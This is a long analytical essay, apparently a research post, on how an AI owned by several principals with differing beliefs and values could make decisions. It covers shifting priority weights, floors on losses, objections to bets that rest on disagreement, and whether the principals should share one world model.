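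Dietrich's rule averages the principals' utilities and multiplies their beliefs. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, red and green are equally likely under the rule, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving it all to either person scores 15. The planner therefore always splits the cake, and each principal expects 20 when they could have expected 27.

In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato proposes a narrower duty to respect unanimity, under which the planner must honour only shared preferences that remain stable in the long run as the principals update on new evidence. This leads back to a utilitarian planner. The planner would not have to honour Alice and Bob's shared preference for their bet, because their agreement ends as soon as either of them sees the cake.

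## The gridworld experiment and the long-run loss of control

Desai and colleagues tried out the theorem on a small grid to see how an agent would settle a bet between two principals and how the agreement would look to the loser as the bet played out. They adapted FrozenLake, a practice environment for reinforcement learning in which an agent crosses a frozen lake by moving one square at a time north, south, east or west. The agent always knows which square it is on.

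Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2, in the top-right corner, and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The outcome of each move is therefore also evidence about which principal's belief is more accurate.

The agent doesn't know which model is right, and the probability it assigns to principal 1's model is also principal 1's priority weight. To plan the route, Desai and colleagues used point-based value iteration, which works out good actions for a sample of possible beliefs (here 331) instead of all of them.

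### Eight successful moves

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent started towards goal 2. Each success was certain under principal 1's model but only 80% likely under principal 2's, so it cut principal 2's relative weight by a fifth. After eight successes, that weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting level. At frame 9, the agent changed course for goal 1. If the two principals had started with equal weights, principal 1 would by then have had about 86% of the total.

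In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had assigned that zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

The two principals took very different risks. Principal 1 could never recover from a slip. Principal 2's beliefs implied a one-in-six chance that the first eight moves would all succeed, but even then, a single later slip before the agent reached goal 1 would have given principal 2 all the control.

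To track the losing principal's expected reward, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each position along the route, using that principal's own model of the ice. In the first run, principal 2 thought until frame 9 that the agent would very probably reach goal 2, and then its expected reward fell sharply. In the second run, principal 1's expected reward fell sharply after one move. An average of 100 simulations is accurate enough to show drops this large.

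The experiment mainly confirms that the program does what the theorem requires. It covers two runs, each in a world that exactly matched one principal's beliefs, and the paper reports no comparison with an agent that used fixed weights. The principals were only models, so neither could do anything when its prospects collapsed. The sudden drop still shows that a losing principal may have no reason to complain until it has already lost.

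### The rate of loss

Real disagreements are usually less extreme than one side being certain and the other seeing a 20% chance of failure. Suppose the jointly owned AI in the river example reads a gauge every day. The upstream state thinks each reading has a 60% chance of being higher than the last, and the downstream state thinks the chance is 50%. The upstream state is right, and each day is independent of the others.

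A higher reading multiplies the upstream state's relative weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a lower one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log of the current weight ratio = log of the starting ratio + the sum of log(P1(o)/P2(o)) over all observations o

Over a long period, the average of those terms settles down to

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

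The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. In general, if q is the true distribution, the average gain per observation is

D(q, P2) − D(q, P1)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a forecast fits the truth. It is zero for a perfect forecast and infinite for a forecast that rules out something that can happen, as principal 1's forecast did on the slippery ice.

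A gain of 0.020 nats a day sounds negligible, but it accumulates. The table assumes equal starting weights.

| Readings | Typical odds in favour of the upstream state | Chance that the downstream state is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 to 1 | 23% |
| 100 | 7.5 to 1 | 18% |
| 500 | about 24,000 to 1 | 1% |

After 500 readings, the AI would typically side with the downstream state only if that state's gain, on the agreed scales, was more than 24,000 times the upstream state's loss. Yet both states would have agreed willingly, because each expects to win. The downstream state forecasts that the odds will move in its favour, also by about 0.020 nats a day.

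The starting weights matter much less in the long run than the effort of bargaining over them would suggest. If the upstream state began with only 1% of the weight, it would typically have an equal share after about 230 readings.

The theorem allows the bet to include observations that nobody cares about. Suppose an AI reads a trivial sensor once a second, and one state correctly assigns a certain signal a probability of 50.1% while the other assigns it 50%. If the readings are independent, the odds would typically reach 24,000 to 1 in the first state's favor in about two months. States sharing an AI with millions of sensors would need to agree on common forecasts for everything they don't seriously disagree about, because otherwise control of the river could depend on a rounding error.

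### Principals that keep learning

These figures assume that the losing side never changes its mind. A principal can instead supply a model that learns, which the theorem allows because the hidden state of the world can include an unknown probability.

Suppose the downstream state starts by giving equal weight to every chance of a higher reading, from 0% to 100%, and updates by Bayes' rule. If 300 of the first 500 readings are higher, the upstream state leads by only about 18 to 1. After 50,000 readings with the same proportion, it leads by about 180 to 1. If the upstream state's fixed forecast had been slightly wrong, the downstream state would eventually have overtaken it.

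*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the economics of traders with different beliefs, contains the general result. When two Bayesian learners can both find the truth, the one with more unknown quantities to estimate falls behind, but the gap in log odds grows only with the logarithm of time. A state that admits uncertainty at the start therefore gives up little and protects itself against losing nearly all control. This is probably a better use of its effort than bargaining over its starting weight.

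### Syndicates and markets

Economists studied shared decisions by people with different beliefs half a century before Critch's theorem. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) considered a syndicate, a group that shares the proceeds of a risky venture. He found a Pareto-optimal way to pay dividends over time in a tractable special case. The group acts like a single individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members.

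This seems to contradict the theorems showing that no single belief and utility can serve people who disagree about both facts and values. But a syndicate chooses how much money to risk and can then settle its members' bets by how it divides the money. An AI deciding whether to drain a river may have no such way to compensate the loser.

Wilson developed the subject in *The theory of syndicates* (1968). Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected his main result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983). They showed that when members' beliefs differ, contracts that make each member's payout a linear function of the total are sufficient for a syndicate of this kind to exist, but not always necessary.

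The long-run question is the subject of Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. In any Pareto-optimal allocation in their model, whether a consumer survives or dwindles to nothing depends entirely on beliefs and discount factors, which measure patience. Starting wealth and attitudes to risk make no difference. The 2008 survey combines the two influences into a "survival index":

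ln(discount factor) − D(truth, the trader's beliefs)

A trader whose index is lower than another's eventually ends up with almost nothing, so patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one trader correctly puts the chance of an event at 60% and values the next period at 0.96 of this one, while another puts the chance at 50% and values the next period at 0.99. The second trader ends up with almost everything. Similarly, if several states owned an AI, a state that cared more about the distant future than the others could end up with most of the control over it, even if its forecasts were somewhat worse.

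These results require a limit on total resources, which may not hold in an economy that a superintelligent AI is expanding. Blume and Easley explain that in a growing economy the shape of people's utility functions matters too, and someone with worse beliefs can come out ahead. Growth also makes losing less painful, because if total resources grow by 3% each step while the loser's share shrinks by 2%, the loser still gets about 1% richer. A state might accept this far more readily than a shrinking share of a river with a fixed flow.

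### When nobody predicts better

Control moves towards the better predictor, but sometimes neither party predicts better. Suppose the gauge is equally likely to rise or fall, but the upstream state puts the chance of a rise at 60% and the downstream state puts it at 40%. Both are equally wrong, so the log of the weight ratio is a random walk with no tendency in either direction, and it never settles down, as QuantEcon explains.

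Each rise multiplies the upstream state's relative weight by 1.5, and each fall divides it by 1.5. After 10,000 readings, the numbers of rises and falls will typically differ by about 80, which puts one state ahead by more than a trillion to one through luck alone. Much later, the other may have almost all the control. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) finds the same swings in markets, where each of two such traders repeatedly goes from owning nearly everything to owning almost nothing. A jointly owned AI could therefore abandon long projects each time control changed hands, although a good planner would allow for these changes.

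Selection can also discard useful disagreement. Suppose the true chance is 50%, one principal says 60% and the other says 45%. Giving the second forecast twice the weight of the first would produce exactly the right answer. But the second principal's forecast is closer to the truth, so its weight keeps growing until the combined forecast is close to 45%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this weakness of the earlier market models, in which picking the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases.

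### Bettors in prediction markets

The closest parallel to the AI theorem comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, betting the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth.

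The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. When the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by

the trader's probability / the market price

This is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of the probability that a trader is right. In one simulation, 100 traders had randomly drawn beliefs that never changed, and an event happened in 10 of 15 rounds. The distribution of wealth closely matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had watched the same rounds.

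Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that such a market can never do much worse than its best trader. They score forecasts by log loss, the sum of ln(1/p) over all rounds, where p is the probability given to what happened. The market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. For two traders who start with equal wealth, the difference is at most 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of rounds or the outcomes.

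That is an excellent guarantee for a forecaster, but a jointly owned AI can forecast well without handing over control. It could combine its principals' predictions this way and still choose its goals by some other rule, although it would then generally give up Pareto optimality.

In practice, many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fifth of it is the same as betting the full amount after moving four-fifths of the way from your own probability to the market's. Two traders with equal wealth who put the probability at 60% and 50% would bet as though they believed 56% and 54%. If 60% is correct, the wealth ratio would at first grow by only 0.004 nats a round, and then more slowly as the price approached 60%. In a simulation with 100 such traders, wealth was much more evenly spread after 150 rounds than under full Kelly betting,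 but the price remained more volatile because it mostly followed recent events.

Principals could slow the shift in control in the same way, by moving their forecasts towards each other before the AI starts. This makes sense if each treats the other's view as evidence, but if they do it only to limit their losses, they give up bets that both want.

### Whether the loser will keep the agreement

Regret alone gives the principals no reason to renegotiate. A Pareto-optimal policy remains the best one for the current priority weights at every later point, so while both weights are positive, no change of plan would help one principal without hurting the other. The downstream state may hate the policy after 500 readings, but it has nothing to offer that the upstream state would accept.

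The losing side may still have leverage, however. If it can switch off the AI, block the pumps or build a rival system, its position depends on what it could get by leaving, and the 24,000-to-1 odds no longer matter. Critch and Russell set the condition that principals uphold the contract after its bets are settled. This becomes more demanding over hundreds of observations, because the losing side gives up less and less by breaking the contract.

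The principals could try to commit themselves by giving up the power to interfere. But the ability to stop the AI also protects against a faulty one, and a principal that keeps an off switch for safety also keeps its bargaining power. Requiring both principals to agree before either could stop the AI would remove that power, but it would also let either of them keep a dangerous system running.

Another possibility is a time limit, such as the one-week example for the Open Agency Architecture's top-level policy. With one gauge reading a day, the expected shift in a week is only 0.14 nats, or odds of 1.15 to 1, compared with about 1,600 to 1 in a year. If the principals returned to their original weights at each renewal, neither could lose much in any one term. However, they could not make the long-term bets that a Pareto-optimal policy would include, and they would have to bargain again every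 week.

### What a floor costs

A more direct protection is to guarantee every principal a minimum, whatever the AI observes. This floor could apply to the priority weights or to what the principals actually receive.

In the cake example, the robot gives away the whole cake only when one person has at least two-thirds of the weight. Guaranteeing that nobody's weight will fall below 30% has no effect, because the loser still gets no cake. A guarantee of 35% makes the robot split the cake every time, which cancels the bet and lowers Alice's and Bob's expected payoffs from 27 to 20 each. When an AI has only a few options, a floor on weights may have no effect or far too large an effect.

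A floor on outcomes works more smoothly if the robot can cut the cake anywhere. If Alice and Bob have logarithmic utilities, the loser gets 10% of the cake without a floor. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed share of a cake that each of them, before seeing the cake, would consider as good as the deal.

| Loser's guaranteed share | Winner's share | Value of the deal to each beforehand |
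|---|---|---|
| 10% (no floor needed) | 90% | 72% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 64% |
| 40% | 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the loser's share from 10% to 20% reduces what each principal expects in advance by less than three percentage points, but further increases make the reduction grow quickly. If the loser could seize 20% by breaking the agreement, the first row was never available, and a 20% floor matches what would happen anyway. A modest floor, near what the loser could get by leaving, therefore seems worth having. A higher one requires the designer to overrule both principals, since each would prefer the bet.

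Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) provide some support for floors in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. They judge outcomes by the true probabilities instead of by what people believe. If everyone is equally patient and starts with something, an allocation that is Pareto optimal in this sense never lets anybody's consumption dwindle to zero. They also simulate restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits, which stop people from staking all their future income on a forecast. Some restrictions did better than unrestricted markets over much of the range of possible true probabilities. The equivalent for an AI would be a cap on how much future control a principal could stake.

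But nobody can choose the best cap without knowing the true probabilities. In one example, two people with logarithmic utility give an event probabilities of 60% and 40%. In the market, each gets 60% of the goods in the case they consider more likely. Judged by the event's true probability, an even split is better for both only if that probability is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, one of them would have done better with the market split.

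Restricting bets can even favor the party with less accurate beliefs. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two traders save by buying the same asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, and the other expects it to triple. The optimist saves more, and no contract lets the accurate trader bet against the mistake. By the tenth period, the accurate trader has less than 3% of the pair's wealth. A designer who limited bets between an AI's principals would need to check whether one of them could gain control in other ways by being too optimistic.

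The design of a weight floor also affects how easily a losing principal can recover. Suppose the downstream state has a 10% floor and has fallen behind by 24,000 to 1, and the river then changes so that the state's 50% forecast becomes correct. If the AI applies the floor but still keeps the full record, the state needs about 490 more readings to draw level. If the AI caps the record at 9 to 1, the state needs about 110. Capping the record works better in a changing world, but it discards evidence that both principals had agreed to bet on.

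## When unanimous approval rests on conflicting beliefs

A floor limits what a principal can lose on a bet that the AI settles. Some economists and philosophers object to the bets themselves. They doubt that unanimous support is a good reason for a planner to carry out a plan if people support it only because they disagree about the facts.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, though either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which would kill him. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each expects

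0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1

This is better than 0, so both want to fight. A planner that respects every shared preference therefore has to rank the duel above no duel.

The duel is worth the risk to a gentleman only if his chance of winning is above five-sixths, which can't be true of both men. Whatever the real odds are, at least one of them is making a mistake by his own values. Their utilities also add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they go home. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, but not that the planner should stop it.

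### Agreement without shared reasons

Mongin calls it *spurious unanimity* when people agree on a choice for incompatible reasons, because their conflicting beliefs and conflicting values cancel out. In his main example, a poor, traditional country could build a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people think the bridge will end their way of life, which they consider backward and would be glad to lose. The others love that way of life and think the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not base its case for paying on this agreement.

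He argues that a planner needs reasons for its ranking, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If the planner may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, it has to rely on the reasons. Here the reasons conflict, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. This doesn't commit it to opposing the bridge, since one group may be right.

People can also agree spuriously on a procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to pass an amendment and others want to block it, and each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Both groups therefore support a two-thirds voting rule. Principals could likewise accept a rule for voting on an AI's deployment, and one side would soon regret accepting it.

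Mongin extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both think the bridge is worthwhile overall. Mongin denies that their agreement binds the planner. His conclusion seems too strong for bargaining, because the parties to a compromise usually value different parts of it.

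*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) instead distinguishes trades based on different tastes from trades based on different beliefs. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can trade, and neither is mistaken, because tastes can't be wrong. Ann and Bill, who each have a dollar, bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third. The same equations describe both trades, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about the chance.

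### Narrower rules for respecting agreement

The 2004 paper applies unanimity only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The planner must be indifferent between two such options whenever everyone else is. A planner that maximises expected utility must therefore average beliefs and utilities separately. Further conditions are needed to make every weight in these averages positive.

The first step of the proof shows why beliefs have to combine this way. Suppose everyone gives an event a 50% chance, but the planner thinks it is more likely. Everyone is then indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it for the same prize, while the planner prefers to bet on it. That breaks the rule, so the planner must also give it a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem supplies the weighted sum of utilities.

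Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, as Mongin shows with an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10%, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then reports the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both say 10%, a planner who averages their reports also gets 10%. But a planner who considers why they both said 10% will realise that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

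*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the 2004 rule because of this problem, known as "complementary ignorance". An earlier version, *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective*, adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule could already pool their private information. Principals with private information should therefore share it before anyone averages their forecasts.

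The 2014 rule, *no-betting Pareto dominance*, has two conditions. Everyone affected must prefer the new option given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it. Nobody has to believe this distribution, and it need not lie between the beliefs people hold.

This allows many deals between people who disagree. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, whose business idea would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She is 90% sure of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who is indifferent to risk, thinks the chance is only 30%. He puts up the million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want this deal if they agreed on any probability of success above one-sixth, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

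The second condition can also be checked without probabilities. For every way of weighting the affected people's utilities, the weighted total must be higher under the new option in at least one state of the world. The duel fails with equal weights, because the total is −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a pure bet can never pass the test when the people betting are risk-averse and start with guaranteed amounts of money. To pass, each person would have to expect more than their guaranteed amount at the same shared odds, and those expectations would add up to more money than there is.

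A designer who knows everyone's utilities, and knows that everyone consents, could apply this test without knowing their beliefs. But the result depends on which states the model includes. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart have 2 units of income each. An investment would leave them with 3 and 0 in the first state, 0 and 3 in the second, and 4 and 4 in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The investment passes because both would want it if the three states were equally likely, even though neither gives the third any chance. This is a serious weakness in the test when it is applied to plans involving a powerful AI, because for almost any plan it is easy to imagine a state in which everyone does very well.

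Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, set aside what each person prefers by their own beliefs. Their planner considers every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, and applies one average at a time to everybody. Their criterion, which they call belief-neutral, has two versions:

- With fixed weights on people's utilities, one plan is better than another if its expected total is at least as high under every average belief and higher under at least one.
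- Without fixed weights, a plan is inefficient if, under every average belief, some alternative would help somebody and hurt nobody. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next. A plan is efficient if no such alternative exists under any of the beliefs.

Their example is a $100 bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90% sure that he was right. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, after which the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50. The bet was therefore worse for the pair than no bet, whatever the probability that the filling was natural.

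The criterion can't rank every pair of plans. Suppose Bob had thought the filling was poisonous, and suppose that finding and removing a poisonous pillow would bring a $100 benefit, with no need to replace it. By Joe's odds the two would lose $35 in total, and by Bob's they would gain $85. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such a case.

They admit that their approach is paternalistic and limit it to cases where the planner has evidence that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They mostly exclude disagreements that come from different priors. Critch and Russell's principals still disagree after hearing each other out, so their disagreements might all come from different priors. A designer would therefore need some independent reason to think one of them was biased.

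Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter rule, *unanimity Pareto*, in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*. It requires that everyone prefer the new option under each party's beliefs, not just their own.

### One bet under each rule

Suppose the upstream and downstream states share a data centre, and each is guaranteed 25 hours of computing a week. Each state's utility is the square root of its weekly hours, so both are averse to risk. The upstream state is 80% sure that the coming season will be dry, and the downstream state is 80% sure that it will be wet. They consider a bet that would give the winner 49 hours a week and the loser 1.

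The guaranteed hours are worth 5 to each state. Each expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 from the bet by its own forecast, so both want it. But their utilities add up to 8 after the bet, whatever the weather, and to 10 without it. The upstream state would want the bet only if it put the chance of a dry season above two-thirds, and the downstream state only if it put that chance below one-third, so they would never both accept if they shared a forecast.

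A second deal combines betting with insurance. Suppose that without a deal the upstream state gets 1 hour if the season is dry and 64 if it is wet, and the downstream state gets the reverse. They could agree to give the upstream state 49 hours if it is dry and 16 if it is wet, with the reverse for the downstream state. By its own forecast, each state then expects a utility of 6.4 instead of 2.4. If both thought dry and wet equally likely, each would still gain, expecting 5.5 instead of 4.5. By the upstream state's forecast, though, the deal lowers the downstream state's expected utility from 6.6 to 4.6.

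The third case uses the original weather bet, but the states will race to build separate AIs if they don't reach an agreement. The winner would have 36 hours and the loser none. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from the race. Neither would sign an agreement that guaranteed 25 hours, which is worth 5, but both would sign the weather bet.

| Rule | Weather bet compared with 25 hours each | Insurance and betting compared with no deal | Weather bet compared with a race |
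|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto | Better | Better | Better |
| Planner with averaged beliefs and utilities, equal weights | Worse | Better | Better |
| No-betting Pareto | Not ranked | Better | Better |
| Unanimity Pareto | Not ranked | Not ranked | Better |
| Belief-neutral, equal weights | Worse | Better | Better |

The "not ranked" verdicts on the simple bet mean that neither option dominates the other under these two rules, not that the guaranteed hours are better, since both states prefer the bet by their own beliefs. The averaging planner scores the bet at 4 and the guarantee at 5. If it used the same weights for beliefs and utilities, it would accept the bet only when one state had more than about 87% of the weight.

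The second deal fares worse under the version of the belief-neutral criterion without fixed weights, which classifies both the deal and the lack of one as inefficient. This is because under any average of the two forecasts, some fixed division of the 65 hours would be better for both states. An equal division would give each state 32.5 hours in any weather. Both states would prefer that to no deal, but they would still prefer the original deal.

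The last column matters most for negotiations over AI. If states race because each overestimates its chances, the race is much like the duel. Replacing it with the weather bet, a less damaging gamble, is an improvement even under the strictest rule. A designer who removed every bet from the shared policy could leave no agreement that both states would sign. The objection to spurious unanimity is therefore much stronger when the principals would otherwise accept a safe division.

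### The case for honouring the bets

Duffie (2014) gives the main reply in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*. He asks why anyone should stop two investors who know that they are trading only because they disagree, if no one else is harmed. He finds the ordinary Pareto principle more persuasive than the principles that would rule out their trade. In his view beliefs are as personal as tastes, so a regulator who respects people's tastes needs a reason to overrule their beliefs. This defence covers fewer bets over a powerful AI, because such bets would often affect people who had no part in them.

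Duffie also points out that a bet can look just like a trade between people with different needs, since choices alone don't separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities. The upstream state could say that it considers dry and wet equally likely, but that computing is worth four times as much to it in a dry season. If it multiplies its utilities by 1.6 for dry weather and by 0.4 for wet, the bet is worth

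0.5 × 1.6 × 7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 5.8

and the guaranteed hours are still worth 5. If the downstream state makes the opposite claim, the two states now share a forecast and both want the bet, so it passes the no-betting test. Principals who know the test could disguise almost any bet in this way. An elicitor would have to find out from other evidence whether dry-season computing was really worth so much more.

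American law limits speculation by banks but allows them to hedge and act as market makers. Duffie doubts that regulators can reliably tell these activities apart, especially on anonymous exchanges where software matches many buyers and sellers. States negotiating over an AI would at least know who the other parties were.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, give a different argument for leaving bets alone. They prove that a regulator can satisfy three conditions only by allowing every trade that all its parties want. The first is that the regulator allows trades between people with identical beliefs. The second is that if it allows several such trades separately, it also allows them together. The third is that if it allows two independent trades together, it also allows either one alone.

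In one example, Ann and Bill are indifferent to risk and have $1 each in both of two possible states. Cai has $2 in the first state and $0.10 in the second, Djal has the reverse, and Cai and Djal both want insurance. Ann and Cai put the chance of the first state at two-thirds, while Bill and Djal put it at one-third. Cai gives Ann a dollar in the first state and receives one in the second. Djal gives Bill a dollar in the second state and receives one in the first. The two people in each trade have identical beliefs, so the regulator allows each trade on its own, and then allows both together.

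But the same payments could also have come from different pairs. Ann's gains match Bill's losses in each state, and Cai's gains match Djal's losses, so the combination is also a bet between Ann and Bill plus an insurance deal between Cai and Djal. The regulator must then allow the bet on its own, by the third condition.

The third condition is the easiest to reject, because dropping Cai and Djal removes the people whose need for insurance justified the trades. But the no-betting and unanimity rules satisfy that condition and violate the second. Ann gains only if the first state is more likely than not, and Bill only if it is less likely, so the combined trade fails the no-betting test even though each half passes. This is a difficulty for a bargaining solver that compares whole policies, because a policy made up of unobjectionable deals between pairs of principals could fail as a whole.

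### When beliefs are ranges of probabilities

In the earlier choice between a fixed and a variable river plan, both states accepted the same credal set, and neither could rank the variable plan above the fixed one. The upstream state's doubt came from the low probabilities of drought in the set, and the downstream state's from the high ones. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* treats such shared doubts as another form of spurious unanimity.

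The paper's remedy is to respect shared doubts only when people have the same tastes about the outcomes. Suppose two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to each of them in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if state A is at least 70% likely. One politician thinks the chance of state A is between 60% and 80%, and the other thinks it is between 20% and 30%. Neither is sure that the reform is worthwhile. Under the earlier approach of Danan and colleagues, a planner could still adopt 80% as its only probability and go ahead with the reform.

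The new rule prevents this. For every pair of probabilities, one from each politician's range, the planner's set must contain some weighted average of the two. If one range includes 60% and the other includes 30%, the planner's set must include a probability no higher than 60%, at which the reform isn't worthwhile. The planner therefore can't approve the reform when both politicians are unsure.

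## One shared world model or each stakeholder's own beliefs

The rules for judging unanimous choices take the parties' beliefs as given. In a jointly owned AI, engineers partly determine which beliefs are used before those rules apply, when they decide whether to train and test policies in one shared world model or in a separate one for each principal.

### What Dalrymple wrote about differing models

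In the 2022 draft, davidad describes a single formal world model under version control. The record shows where stakeholders defer to each other and where they "agree to disagree", but the training system looks for policies that do well "relative to a formal world model". In a note on governance that he wrote four months later, and that Kolly and Segerie published, he expects the architecture to collect "independent goal specifications and even differing world-models" from several stakeholders and then bargain over policies.

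The two statements are easy to reconcile as descriptions of how to store beliefs. Dalrymple's list of early projects includes tools for "forking edits to world-models", much as programmers who share code keep a main version and separate branches. He also describes a model built from credal sets as "really a large class of world models", so it can include rival views.

The statements are harder to combine as instructions for the bargaining solver. The solver could pool all the branches into one credal set and judge everyone's interests by that set, or it could judge the upstream state's interests by the upstream branch and the downstream state's by the downstream branch. The 2022 draft fits pooling better, because its design trains and checks every policy against one model, however wide. The governance note fits separate judgments better, although it doesn't exclude pooling. Dalrymple did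 not specify in either text which he meant.

He also suggested starting with simplified worlds and a scheme like futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on goals and let betting markets predict how to reach them. Forecasters would model what each action leads to, and a broader group of stakeholders would say how much they value the results. The stakeholders' own forecasts would then play no part in the bargain. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British agency that funds Dalrymple's later programme, has a similar emphasis. It asks for bargaining methods that can handle differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences, but does not mention differences in belief.

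### The cake under each design

Critch and Russell write that the theorem on shifting control requires the AI to use "each principal's own world-model". Their cake example can show what a shared model would change. Alice and Bob can either split a cake or bet on its color, in which case Alice gets all of it if it looks red and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. The solver uses Nash's rule, and if they don't agree, neither gets any cake.

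| Beliefs the solver uses | Bet, Alice and Bob | Split, Alice and Bob | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own: 90% red for Alice, 10% for Bob | 27 and 27 | 20 and 20 | Bet |
| One shared forecast: 50% red | 15 and 15 | 20 and 20 | Split |
| One shared forecast: Alice's 90% red | 27 and 3 | 20 and 20 | Split |
| One shared credal set: 10% to 90% red, worst case for each person | 3 and 3 | 20 and 20 | Split |

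Under any shared probability, the bet is worse than splitting the cake, because a whole cake is worth 30 in total, whoever gets it, and a split cake is worth 40. The credal set makes the bet look much worse, but it isn't needed to rule the bet out.

Pessimism can also rule out a plan that would remain acceptable under a shared forecast. Suppose Ana is 80% sure the weather will be dry and Ben is 80% sure it will be wet. Their robot could garden in dry weather and clean the kitchen in wet weather, or it could ignore the weather and toss a coin to choose between the two jobs.

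| Beliefs the solver uses | Follow the weather, Ana and Ben | Toss a coin, Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | 8 and 6.4 | 4.4 and 4 |
| One shared forecast: 40% dry | 4 and 4.8 | 3.2 and 4 |
| One shared credal set: 20% to 80% dry, worst case for each person | 2 and 1.6 | 2.6 and 4 |

Ana and Ben both prefer to follow the weather, and they would still prefer it if they agreed on 40%. The plan therefore passes the no-betting test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed for spurious unanimity. The pessimistic solver still rejects it, because it assumes a wet day when calculating Ana's prospects and a dry day when calculating Ben's. Someone who dislikes bets based on disagreement might welcome the solver's result for the cake, but that dislike gives them no reason to welcome the rejection of this plan.

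Engineers can't correct this by waiting until the bargaining starts to bring in the principals' own forecasts, because the solver chooses among policies that training has already produced. In a simulator where red and green are equally likely, the cake bet never scores highest, whatever weights the engineers put on Alice's and Bob's goals, so it wouldn't be among the solver's options. The engineers would have to run each candidate policy in both principals' models during training, scoring Alice's interests in hers and Bob's in his.

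### Safety proofs

The best reason to share a world model is that people need to be able to rely on the same safety proof. Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that nobody can prove an AI is safe in the physical world without a mathematical model of its surroundings. One of his sample requirements is that the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The model supplies both the effects of the AI's actions and what would have happened otherwise. Because the proof treats the model as "ground truth" about what might occur, he wants teams of people to audit the model.

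A proof based on the upstream state's hydrology gives the downstream state little reassurance if it thinks that hydrology is wrong. Ammann similarly argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that proofs passed between organisations are useful only to the extent that the parties are willing to act on them.

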